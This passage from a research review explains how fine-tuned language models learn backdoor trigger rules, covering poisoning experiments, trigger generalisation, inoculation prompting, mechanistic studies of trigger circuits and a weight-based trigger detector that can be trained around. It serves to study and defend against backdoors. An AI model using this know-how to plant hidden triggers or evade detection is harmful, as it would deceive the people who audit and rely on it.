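Lelle tried 42 prefixes in ten categories to find out what the models were responding to. Some cited other RFCs, while others cited different technical authorities in the same form, such as ISO (international standards), OWASP (guidance on web security) and CWE (a catalogue of software weaknesses). Lelle also trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family, on the same data with 25 trigger examples. One of three Llama runs learned the rule only weakly, so the table shows the other two.

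| Prefix | Qwen 1.5B, 20 examples | Qwen 1.5B, 25 examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 examples | Llama 1B, 25 examples (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained citation | 53% | 100% | 100% | 97%, 90% |
| The same with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% | 74%, 69% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 26% | 92% | 96% | 26%, 21% |
| RFC citations without a section | 20% | 81% | 90% | 27%, 22% |
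| A section reference alone | 0% | 3% | 5% | 27%, 23% |
| Other technical authorities with a section | 4% | 20% | 17% | 48%, 43% |
| Other technical authorities without a section | 3% | 16% | 18% | 59%, 54% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 1% | 3% | 5% | 48%, 45% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% | 22%, 19% |
| Claims of authority | 0% | 1% | 1% | 8%, 1% |

The Qwen columns come from single runs, so the figure for the trained citation at 20 examples is 53 per cent here, compared with a three-run average of 73 per cent.

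With 50 examples, Qwen responded to almost any RFC citation, with or without a section number, but it responded to ISO, OWASP and CWE citations of the same form only 17 per cent of the time. It had therefore learned to respond mainly to "RFC", rather than to any technical citation with a section number. It also responded weakly to technical references in general, since 17 per cent is still well above the 3 per cent for random phrases. The word "per" had little effect by itself, because several of the section references and legal citations began with it and the response rates for those categories stayed at 5 per cent or below.

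Lelle calls this generalisation at the level of tokens. That description may be slightly too narrow, because the model also responded every time to the lower-case citation, and "rfc" is normally a different token from "RFC".

Lelle also suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal citation and later reorganises the rule around "RFC". With 20 examples, other RFC citations with a section worked about half as often as the trained one, but with 25 they worked 92 per cent as often. The same pattern can arise without any reorganisation. If the score starts at −4, then with 20 examples the trained citation raises it by about 4.1, enough to work 53 per cent of the time, and the other RFC citations raise it by about 3.0, or 72 per cent as much. With 25 examples, the other citations raise it by about 6.4. If that is still 72 per cent of the trained citation's effect, the trained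 citation should work 99 per cent of the time, which is hard to tell from 100 per cent in a test on 60 prompts. The calculation is rough because each rate is an average over many prompts, but it shows that the condition need not have changed as the rule got stronger.

Llama learned a different condition. It responded less often to new RFC citations than to other authorities, the opposite of what we would expect if "RFC" were the condition. Lelle then sorted the prefixes by their first letters. In the two successful runs, prefixes starting with "per" got label B 90 and 84 per cent of the time, while all other prefixes got it 10 and 6 per cent of the time. The categories had hidden this pattern because most of them contained both kinds of prefix.

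Two prefixes support this reading. "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" has every part of the trained citation, but in capitals, and it worked only 8 and 5 per cent of the time. "Perfunctory effervescent loquacity", typed in lower case and included as a meaningless control, worked 90 and 85 per cent of the time. According to Lelle, Llama's tokeniser gives "perfunctory" the same first token as the citation, "per". Each result comes from a single prefix, and Lelle looked for the "per" pattern only after seeing the data. But the results of the weak third run differed in the same direction, at 25 per cent with "per" and 10 per cent without.

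An ordinary test of leakage would hardly have revealed this. The two Llama models still labelled about 96 per cent of ordinary test prompts correctly, compared with 98 per cent for models trained without trigger examples. Few ordinary prompts begin with "per", so even a very loose condition may cause few errors on them. Because Lelle always put the prefix at the start, the tests don't show whether "per" would also work in the middle of a sentence.

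It is not clear why the two models differ. Lelle mentions differences in the tokenisers, in how common each word was in pretraining, and in whether a model gives more weight to the first word or to the most informative one. Any of these could make one feature stronger than the others, so that the model relies on it more.

The results also depend on the trigger. Lelle trained the smaller Qwen model on a longer phrase made of common English words and ending in an arbitrary code, "A7X". With 25 examples, three runs reached 82, 90 and 67 per cent. In the first of these runs, changing the code to "A7Z" or replacing the verb lowered the rate only to 78 per cent, but putting the whole phrase in capitals lowered it to 42 per cent. Other kinds of prefix, including all the RFC citations, had almost no effect.

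Lelle concludes that the model had learned a combination of several words, possibly because the phrase has no single rare word to rely on. The results also fit a condition based on just one of the words that the tests left in place, since none of the variants dropped a word. Removing those words one at a time would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Word order and similar words

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter trigger whose two words can be separated. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They inserted the name "James Bond" into 150 examples, or 3 per cent of the training set, and gave those examples the wrong label. They then tested the models on classification tasks that were not in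 the training data.

The trigger rate was between 89 and 99 per cent, depending on the model. When "Tom Jerry", which had not been used in training, was inserted as a baseline, about 20 per cent of the texts still got the wrong label. A rate of 20 per cent in these experiments therefore means no response to the trigger.

In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, "James" alone produced the trained label 43 per cent of the time and "Bond" alone 41 per cent, compared with a baseline of 20 per cent. If each word added a fixed amount to the score, the two together would reach about 67 per cent. The full name reached 87 per cent in the same comparison, so the combination had an effect beyond that of the separate words.

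Reversing the name to "Bond James" lowered the rate considerably. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the order of the words as well as their presence. But the models may not have learned the order from these examples alone, because a pretrained model has already learned "James Bond" as a name. If it has an internal feature for the character, the rule could rely on that feature, which "Bond James" would activate less. A made-up two-word name would be a better test.

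They also replaced one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind". The rate dropped but stayed well above the baseline, which they take as a sign that the rule carries over to words with similar embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent tokens). But "James Bind" still contains "James", which alone gives a rate of 43 per cent. To measure the effect of similarity, we would have to compare "James Bind" with "James" followed by an unrelated word.

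A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity matters. It used models trained on "James Bond" and additional two-word triggers, chosen by how close their embeddings were to those of the original words. When the added triggers were close, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the rate for "James" alone rose from 43 to 71 per cent. It rose to 52 per cent with moderately close triggers and stayed at 43 per cent with distant ones. The rate for the full name was 87 to 88 per cent throughout.

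The gradient calculation predicts this. If all the triggers have similar first words, every example strengthens the model's response to whatever those words share, and that shared feature becomes enough to trigger the behaviour on its own. Training on varied triggers with a common feature therefore broadens the rule, even when the original trigger still produces the behaviour at the same rate.

### Training on wrong triggers

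Lelle's training labels fit a condition based on "per", "RFC", the number or the whole citation equally well. Qwen and Llama learned different conditions from the same examples, and Qwen learned another kind of condition from a different phrase. So the base model and the trigger both affect which condition the model learns, at least when the training set has no examples with similar but wrong triggers. Adding such examples is the most direct way to make some of the possible conditions fit the labels worse than others.

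Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower condition in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained thousands of rank-1 adapters, each of which makes a model bring up one topic when the prompt begins with the right code. In their example, the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is 432123" and asks whether language models are smart. The model responds by comparing language models to basketball stars. The trigger is the first three digits, 432. When the code is 123456, or when there is no code, the model gives an ordinary answer.

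A training set for such a condition has three parts: prompts $R$ with the right trigger, prompts $W$ with a wrong one, and prompts $N$ with none. If $y^{*}_x$ is the reply about the special topic and $y_x$ the ordinary answer to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{x \in R} \ell(x, y^{*}_x) + \sum_{x \in W} \ell(x, y_x) + \sum_{x \in N} \ell(x, y_x),$$

where $\ell$ is the fine-tuning loss defined earlier, which Goel and colleagues also use.

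The prompts in $W$ share the wording around the code with the prompts in $R$, so training on them lowers the weights for that wording and leaves the weights for the right digits unchanged. This happens even though nothing in the loss marks an example as having a wrong trigger.

To see the size of the effect in the toy model, we replace the private weights with one weight for the wording "Your SEP code is" and another for the right digits, and keep the common weight. After one step of training on 20 trigger examples and 20 contrast examples without a code, the model has a 73 per cent chance of giving the trained reply to a prompt with a wrong code. After five steps the chance is still 65 per cent, because no contrast example contains the wording.

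If ten of the contrast examples are replaced with wrong-code ones, the first step is almost the same. At the second step, each wrong-code example has an error of 0.73, compared with 0.05 for an example without a code, so it contributes about fifteen times as much to the update. That step lowers the rate for wrong codes to 12 per cent, and the rate is 12 per cent again after the fifth. After five steps, the rate for the right code is 95 per cent instead of 99.

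Wrong triggers narrow the condition the model learns, but only in the respects they cover. The code 123456 differs from 432123 in each of its first three digits, so a model that checks only whether the code starts with a 4 would get all three of Goel and colleagues' example prompts right. Codes such as 431 and 482 would be harder tests. In the same way, Souly and colleagues' similar-looking phrase sometimes set off the switch to German when the model had trained on batches containing only trigger documents.

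Asking a model to state its own condition has not worked so far. Goel and colleagues trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The adapter named the hidden topics well, averaging 4.8 out of 5 in one model. When they trained it to name the trigger digits instead, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that recognising a code may be much easier than working backwards from recognition to the code. Researchers therefore still have to find conditions by trying prompts or examining the network's internals.

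### Contrast examples under varied prompts

A trigger can also be an instruction. In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train a model on replies with an unwanted trait put a request for that trait in front of the examples. They want the model to show the trait only when the request is present.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied how contrast examples reduce leakage of the trait. In one of its six set-ups, most of the training replies were in French and written in capitals, and the model was supposed to keep replying in French but use capitals only on request. The contrast examples were French replies without the capitals, and they made up 5 per cent of the training set.

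One experiment compared three ways of using the same contrast examples. On average, leakage was highest when they had the same request in front of them as all the other examples, lower when they had a standard prompt about being a helpful assistant, and lowest when they had many different prompts, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the request.

Poetic style was an exception to the average result. When it was the unwanted trait, the single standard prompt produced more leakage than using the request everywhere, while varied prompts produced less than the single prompt. One possible reason is that a single prompt can itself become a trigger. The model could fit the training data perfectly by learning to write plainly when it sees the helpful-assistant prompt and poetically otherwise. Varied prompts make that condition harder to learn because the main thing they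 share is that they don't ask for the trait.

How often the model trained on contrast examples mattered more than how many different ones it saw. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the 5 per cent until they filled a quarter of the training positions, leakage fell to about the same level as with 25 or 50 per cent distinct contrast examples and no repetition.

Wrong replies among the contrast examples raised leakage substantially. Ordinary replies to prompts with the request had little effect on leakage, but they lowered the trigger rate, and the trait weakened roughly in proportion to their share. Likelihood training should have this effect, because if 30 per cent of the training replies to a trigger are ordinary, the loss is lowest when the model gives ordinary replies 30 per cent of the probability.

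They also used wrong triggers to teach a condition with two requirements, the request and a password. Replies in the training examples had the trait when both were present, and lacked it when the password was missing or wrong. In tests, the request alone or the password alone produced much less of the trait than the two together. They also tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one, and even the most effective of these twelve produced much less of the trait than the right password did.

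Africa and Holmes (2026) later had less success with the same password method. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, they found that variants of the password could bring the trait back. Including wrong passwords in training can teach a model to check the password, but doesn't guarantee that it checks every character.

### Leakage on six kinds of prompt

Africa and Holmes measured leakage on six kinds of prompt, none of which asked for the trait. Leakage on each kind is evidence about a different condition the model could have learned. One of their tasks uses a harmless trait and the request "You express unpopular aesthetic preferences." The examples in the table are invented to fit that request.

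| Kind of prompt | Invented example | What a high rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt before the question | (none) | A general habit |
| Same structure, ordinary instruction | "You give clear gardening instructions." | The form of the sentence is enough |
| Negation of the request | "You never express unpopular aesthetic preferences." | The words count, whatever the sentence means |
| A shared keyword | "You teach a course on aesthetic theory." | One word is enough |
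| A neighbouring subject | "You help people choose furniture." | The topic is enough |
| An unrelated character | "You are a retired ship's captain." | Any unusual prompt is enough |

The negated request has similar wording but the opposite meaning, so it helps show which of the two the model learned. Africa and Holmes cite earlier work in which prompts similar in form to the request triggered the trained behaviour even when they meant the opposite. This is hard to explain if the model had learned what the request means, and Llama's response to "perfunctory" is the same kind of result.

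Their own method replaces the English request with a new token that users can't type. They first freeze the rest of the model and train the token's embedding on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, so that the token stands for the trait. They then use the token as the trigger in fine-tuning, and remove it from the vocabulary before anyone uses the model.

Answers on the aesthetic task were scored from 0 to 1 by how unpopular their preferences were. Averaged over the six kinds of prompt, the scores in three models were 0.098, 0.098 and 0.105 with the new token, compared with 0.095, 0.089 and 0.109 with the English request and the same contrast examples. The choice of trigger therefore made almost no difference to average leakage. But this average can't show which condition a model has learned, because a high score on negations and low scores elsewhere could give the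 same average as a little leakage on all six.

As a control, Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models with a new trigger token whose embedding was copied from that of the word "thing", skipping the step that gives the token its meaning. In two of the three models, typing "thing" then brought out the trait almost as strongly as the token itself, even though the word had not been the trigger in any training example. It worked because the model represented the word in nearly the same way as the token, so what counts as a similar trigger depends on the model's representations and not just on spelling or meaning.

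They also tried to bring out the trait in other ways, using 21 typed prompts that included the English request, translations of it and strings that look like the token. In the aesthetic task, the most effective prompt raised the OLMo model's score by 0.18 after training with the English request, by 0.16 after training with the copied token and by 0.07 after training with the trained token. In Qwen, the three increases differed little (0.16, 0.14 and 0.13), and in Gemma no prompt raised the score by more than 0.03.

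All these figures are increases over the original model's score under the same prompt. Subtracting that score is necessary because a model can follow a typed request for unpopular tastes without having learned any trigger rule. The marigold rule doesn't have this problem, because the word "marigold" is not an instruction to write a sentence about a harbour.

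## Evidence from inside the model: new machinery or a new link to old behaviour

Tests with altered triggers show which prompts produce the trained reply, but not what changed inside the network. Fine-tuning might have built the behaviour from nothing, or the model might already have had the behaviour and learned only to connect it to a new cue. GPT-3.5-turbo could write German before it was trained to switch languages, so it only had to learn when to do so. If most trigger rules are like this, it is less surprising that a few dozen examples are enough, because the model has much less to learn when it already has the behaviour. The harbour reply is harder to explain this way. The original model could already use every word in "The harbour is closed.", but nothing in it connected that sentence to flowers or made it a standard reply.

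### Activations, attention and patching

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from prompt to output. A transformer keeps a running vector of them for each token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately.

Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token's vector. The amount that token $t$ takes from an earlier token $s$ depends on how well $t$'s query matches $s$'s key:

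$$a_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The head then adds up the values, weighted by these amounts, and passes the result to token $t$. The model predicts the start of its reply from the vector of the prompt's last token, so any information about an earlier "marigold" has to reach that token through attention.

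Activation patching tests which of these components matter. Researchers run the model on a prompt $x$ with the trigger and a matching prompt $\tilde{x}$ without it. They then run $\tilde{x}$ again, but replace one component's activation with the one from $x$, and measure the change in the log-probability of the trained reply's first token $y$:

$$\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

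If copying one head's output from a marigold prompt into a tulip prompt raised the probability of "harbour" from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, $\Delta$ would be 4.6. That head would then carry much of the information that the trigger was present.

### A rank-64 adapter that uses one direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on several tasks. In one, they trained it to always pick the risky option in invented scenarios, or to always pick the safe one. In another, they trained it to predict the outputs of a numerical function identified only by a code name. They gave a single layer a rank-64 adapter, which could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions.

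The adapter changed the model's activations along roughly one direction. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. Almost all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors pointed in the same or exactly opposite directions. The adapter was therefore doing nearly the same thing as a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

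For the model trained to be safe, they could partly interpret this vector by checking which vocabulary tokens it made more likely. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce". They therefore suggest that the original model already had a representation of caution, which other parts of the network used, and that training added a way to activate it. The vector for a code-named city gave only meaningless fragments, so this explanation is well supported for risk but less so for other behaviours.

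Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Gemma-2-9B to make risky economic decisions and then asked it about its own attitude to risk. With a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, in a single layer, all its answers matched the training, as they did with a rank-32 adapter in every layer. A single steering vector did equally well. Vectors for risk and for an unrelated coding task were nearly orthogonal (cosines between −0.27 and 0.19), so they don't just reflect fine-tuning in general.

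A taste for risk applies to every prompt, though, so none of this yet involves a trigger.

### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They then tried to get the same behaviour by adding one steering vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. With this vector, the model chose correctly about 100 per cent of the time on new examples of the same kind.

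The vector contains no information about the prompt, so if the rest of the network were linear, it would shift the scores by the same amount everywhere. But attention is not linear, because it multiplies queries by keys, and Wang and colleagues propose that the vector works through that multiplication.

Suppose the last token's vector is $h$ and the steering vector is $u$. Leaving aside the rescaling that each layer applies, the query changes from $W_Q h$ to $W_Q h + W_Q u$, so the match with an earlier token $s$ changes by

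$$\frac{(W_Q u) \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Training can learn a $u$ for which $W_Q u$ aligns with the trigger's key and is roughly orthogonal to other keys. The last token then attends more to the trigger when it is in the prompt. If the trigger's value vector happens to point partly towards risk, this extra attention pushes the model towards the risky option. When the trigger is absent, no key matches and attention stays about the same.

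The softmax makes this a fairly sharp switch. In a prompt of 50 tokens with equal scores, each token gets 2 per cent of the attention. If the vector adds 5 to the trigger's score, its share rises to $e^5/(e^5+49)$, or about 75 per cent.

Tokens receive information only from earlier ones, so adding a vector at the last token doesn't change the trigger's key and value. On this account, the original model could already distinguish the trigger from other text and slightly associated it with risk. Training added only the query, which makes this a very clear case of a new link to old behaviour.

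To test the account, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. The trigger stopped working when they did this in every layer. This also counts against a simpler explanation, in which the original model already favoured risk slightly more when the trigger was present, and the vector only shifted the threshold to fall between prompts with and without it. A constant shift should not need altered queries. But restoring the queries undoes every change in what the last token attends to, so the test doesn't show that the trigger was the token that gained attention, or that its value pointed towards risk. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

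Steering vectors do not always work through queries. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. Freezing all the attention scores reduced the vectors' effect by only 8.83 per cent, so they acted mainly by changing what the heads copied, rather than which tokens the heads copied from. The two results may well be compatible, because a vector meant to cause refusal on every prompt does not have to distinguish between prompts, as one meant to respond to a trigger must.

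A larger gap in the argument is that a vector sufficient for the behaviour need not be what an adapter learns in ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' adapters also learned the trigger rule, but the published comparison of adapter directions leaves that task out. For one code-named function, vectors trained with different random seeds had the same effect but low cosine similarity to each other. So there are many sufficient solutions, and finding one is weak evidence about which one a given training run learned.

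The model also could not report its rule. Earlier work had found that models trained on this task could say whether they had a trigger. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model did worse on such questions with either the adapter or the vector than without them. The query account would explain this, because a question about triggers doesn't contain the trigger, so the altered query has nothing to match. It also fits Goel and colleagues' failure to get models to name their trigger digits.

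### Switching to French or German

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked directly for shared components. They studied Gaperon, a family of mostly English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted two harmless rules during pretraining. One three-word, Latin-looking phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. For comparison, Lasnier and colleagues made up ten fake phrases for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one.

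Patching activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs showed that the model detects the phrase in its early layers. In most cases, the model gathered information about the phrase at its last token, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the layers.

They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. One ranking used the patching effect of the real trigger on the probability of a French continuation. The other used no trigger at all, and compared a French opening with an English one. If the top ten heads in the two rankings have $m$ heads in common, the overlap (the Jaccard index) is

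$$J = \frac{m}{20 - m}.$$

The overlap between the two sets of ten heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets of ten would give less than 0.01. The top shared head also produced similar output in both situations, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80 in every case except French in the smallest model. The heads important for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, were largely the same ones.

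"Hijack" in the title fairly describes only part of the mechanism, since four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten for ordinary language. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because Gaperon trained on so much French that it has other ways to produce it.

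The steps between recognising the phrase and writing French are less familiar. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 seem to combine the pieces of each word, then the three words, into a signal at the phrase's last token. Scrambling the phrase almost eliminated the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that standard tests for the current language don't detect, and the last MLP contributes most to turning it into French words. The model therefore appears to have developed a recogniser and a separate route for its signal, which leads to ordinary French output.

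Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, separated these parts further with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature, and $h_j$ is how strongly it is present. Setting $h_j$ to zero tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature, and adding $d_j$ to prompts without the trigger tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

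In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features in attention outputs distinguished triggered prompts perfectly but did not control the output language. Removing one such set did not reduce the switching. Features in the running vector had much more effect. At layer 15, removing the selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding a single feature produced French on 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger. For German, removal cut the rate from 92 per cent to zero, but adding the same kind of feature had almost no effect.

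Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1 per cent of the training text, but another of their results suggests a different reason. When they trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, they found features that induced French 91 per cent of the time and German 93 per cent. Yet passing activations through these autoencoders stopped the German trigger from working and left the French one working only 16 per cent of the time. So the model has an internal direction that is enough to produce German, and the autoencoders captured it but lost the path from the trigger to German output. The features that recognise the German trigger are therefore probably separate from the feature that produces German, with a learned connection between them.

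All of this evidence comes from models that learned the triggers during pretraining, alongside the languages. No version of Gaperon had learned French but not the trigger, so we can't conclude from the shared heads that the trigger was attached to a mechanism that already existed.

### The original model with a fine-tuned prompt

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used both a fine-tuned model and the original model it was trained from. A language model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed, and later tokens get their information about earlier ones from this store. Loos and Eberle processed a prompt with the fine-tuned model, gave the stored keys and values to the original model, and let the original model write the reply with its own unchanged weights. If the reply shows the trained behaviour, the original model must already have been able to produce that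 behaviour.

The experiment gave the original model the fine-tuned model's keys and values, for twelve trained behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most conventions, such as always answering in German, transferred well, though answering in lower case reached only about 48 per cent in one model. Skills mostly did not transfer. A model fine-tuned to extract records into a structured format, or to parse sentences into trees, still needed its new weights while it was writing. Giving a fine-tuned model the original model's keys and values mostly removed the conventions but affected the skills much less.

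Loos and Eberle conclude that fine-tuning for such conventions may work like steering written into the prompt. Most of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as the formatting markers around the user's message. We would expect this, because gradients add up on whatever the examples have in common.

None of their behaviours depended on a trigger. For a trigger rule, the obvious place to change the stored keys and values would be at the trigger word, since it appears in all the trigger examples and none of the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the trigger's keys and values stay the same and only the last token's queries change. An ordinary adapter can change either or both. The division between conventions and skills also depends on how the model was trained, because models trained with higher learning rates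 or full fine-tuning relied less on the stored keys and values.

The same division may explain a disagreement in earlier work on circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that the circuit a model used to keep track of objects in a story survived fine-tuning and kept its function. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same for identifying who receives something in a sentence, even after long training. However, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) points out that models could already do that task well. On tasks where fine-tuning brought a real improvement, it found new circuits, formed mostly by changes in the connections between components. Whether fine-tuning builds new machinery or links to existing behaviour therefore seems to depend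 on what the model could already do.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

If training makes a model sensitive to a new cue, the weights that process the cue must have changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that this change can be specific enough for a researcher to identify the trigger without running the fine-tuned model.

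Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training set also had contrast examples with wrong triggers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so neither word was a reliable cue by itself.

The method takes the difference $\Delta W$ between the fine-tuned weights and those of a clean reference model. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it takes the vector $x_l[k]$ that normally represents this token at layer $l$ of the original model, and measures how much the change in weights would affect it:

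$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices that read the token's vector, either in the attention part or in the MLP. This score alone is almost useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained several clean models and measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above that token's average across them.

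In all 14 ordinary test cases, the top-scoring word or word fragment, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the trigger phrase. For "Quartz ledger:" it was "ledger". Khilar settled the formula before inventing the test phrases, but the method has been tested only on models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar also shows that someone who knows the formula can train a model to evade it.

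The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method reads only every second layer, and the rule seems to have been spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers. In one case, the method still identified the trigger after further training had destroyed the behaviour.

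In a second experiment, Khilar tested the mechanism more directly by editing the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. The trigger rate fell from 100 to 14 per cent on average across 17 models. Doing the same with a random token lowered it to 65 per cent, so part of the drop comes from general damage. The rest suggests that the early layers use the trigger's token, which agrees with the early recognition in Gaperon. Neither experiment shows much about where the reply comes from, and here too the models could already repeat a user's suggestion.

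### A reply the model did not already have

A pretrained model can already make risky choices, write in German or French, and agree with the user. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of a model trained to reply with an arbitrary fixed sentence, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that other kinds of trained reply may work differently.

The query account would have trouble explaining the marigold rule. It requires the trigger's value to already point towards the trained reply, and nothing about marigolds favours "harbour" over thousands of other words. Fine-tuning would have to change some weights so that a mention of a marigold makes the model start with the harbour sentence. That would be new machinery, but perhaps very little, because a rank-1 adapter on one matrix can respond to one direction in its input and add a different one to its output.

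MLPs are a likely place for this change, since an MLP can map an internal state to an output not previously connected to that state. Lelle's patching experiments on arbitrary labels pointed to MLPs in the middle and late layers. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) studied small models trained to give another kind of reply. It likewise found that the trigger acquired its own internal state and that MLPs were mainly responsible for the triggered behaviour, while the attention heads did not need to change.

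The rest of the sentence doesn't depend on the trigger, so the model may store it separately from the link from the trigger to the first word. Loos and Eberle's method could test this by processing a marigold prompt with a model fine-tuned on the marigold rule, then having the original model write the reply from the stored keys and values. If the original model wrote the whole sentence, the prompt's representation would contain everything needed to produce it. If it began with "The harbour" but then continued differently, the link to the first word would be in the prompt's representation and the rest of the sentence in the new weights.

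## Evidence that models also memorise single examples

A model can learn a trigger rule from a few dozen examples without memorising any one of them. But fine-tuning can also make a model memorise a single example after one or a few exposures. So fast learning alone is poor evidence that a model has learned a rule.

### Training loss that falls in steps

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) is an early report of models memorising single examples. While fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions for a competition, Howard and Whitaker noticed that the training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second and third epochs and hardly changed during the rest of each. It fell from 0.8 to 0.5, then from 0.5 to below 0.2. If the loss covers only the answer, the typical probability of the right answer rose from 45 per cent to 61, and then to more than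 82.

The first drop in loss comes between the last batch of the first epoch, whose questions are new to the model, and the first batch of the second epoch, whose questions it has trained on once. The weights are almost the same for both batches, so a general improvement at answering science questions can't explain the drop. The size of the drop is a generalisation gap, measured in loss instead of accuracy, and Feldman's result relates that gap to the average memorisation score.

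Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug in their software library, but other people saw the same steps with their own training code. They also wondered whether low-rank adapters were responsible, but people reported seeing the steps in full fine-tuning too. These were informal reports from an online community, so Howard and Whitaker ran their own experiment. They trained for two epochs without reshuffling the data, and in each epoch they raised the learning rate over the first tenth and then gradually lowered it. If the model memorises more at higher learning rates, the second-epoch loss should be lowest on questions it was first trained on at a high rate. The loss did fall sharply when training reached those questions, and it rose again towards the end, on questions from the low-rate part of the first epoch.

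Whitaker isolated the effect of repetition in a companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*. Llama-2-7B's loss fell in sudden steps when the model trained on 5,000 coding examples for three epochs. The steps disappeared when it trained on 15,000 different examples for one epoch, which takes the same number of updates.

The memorisation did not stop the model from improving on new questions. In one three-epoch run, Howard and Whitaker saw both loss and accuracy on held-out questions rise in the last epoch. The loss got worse because the model had become overconfident, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. They suggest that pretraining leaves a model in a region where the loss changes smoothly, which would let Adam take large steps, but they did not test this.

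### One exposure for recognition, three for recall

A lower loss on a training example shows that the model retained something from it, but the model may still be unable to reproduce it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested recognition and recall separately in 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained one to three times on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. In the recognition test, a model passed a trial if its loss was lower on a training sentence than on a comparison sentence. Almost all the models did very well after one exposure, and they were nearly perfect after two.

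In the hardest version for ordinary text, the comparison sentence differed by one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". A pretrained model may already prefer the writer's own word to a substitute, so some of that success may not come from memory. Lists of 25 random words avoid this problem because none of them make sense. After a single exposure, the models preferred the lists they had trained on to other random lists.

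Orhan also compared random lists from training with new ordinary sentences. One exposure reversed the models' initial preference for ordinary sentences, but this could happen if the models had simply learned to predict random words in general. The rise in loss on ordinary sentences is consistent with that. The comparison between two random lists rules out this explanation, because learning to predict random words in general would favour both lists equally.

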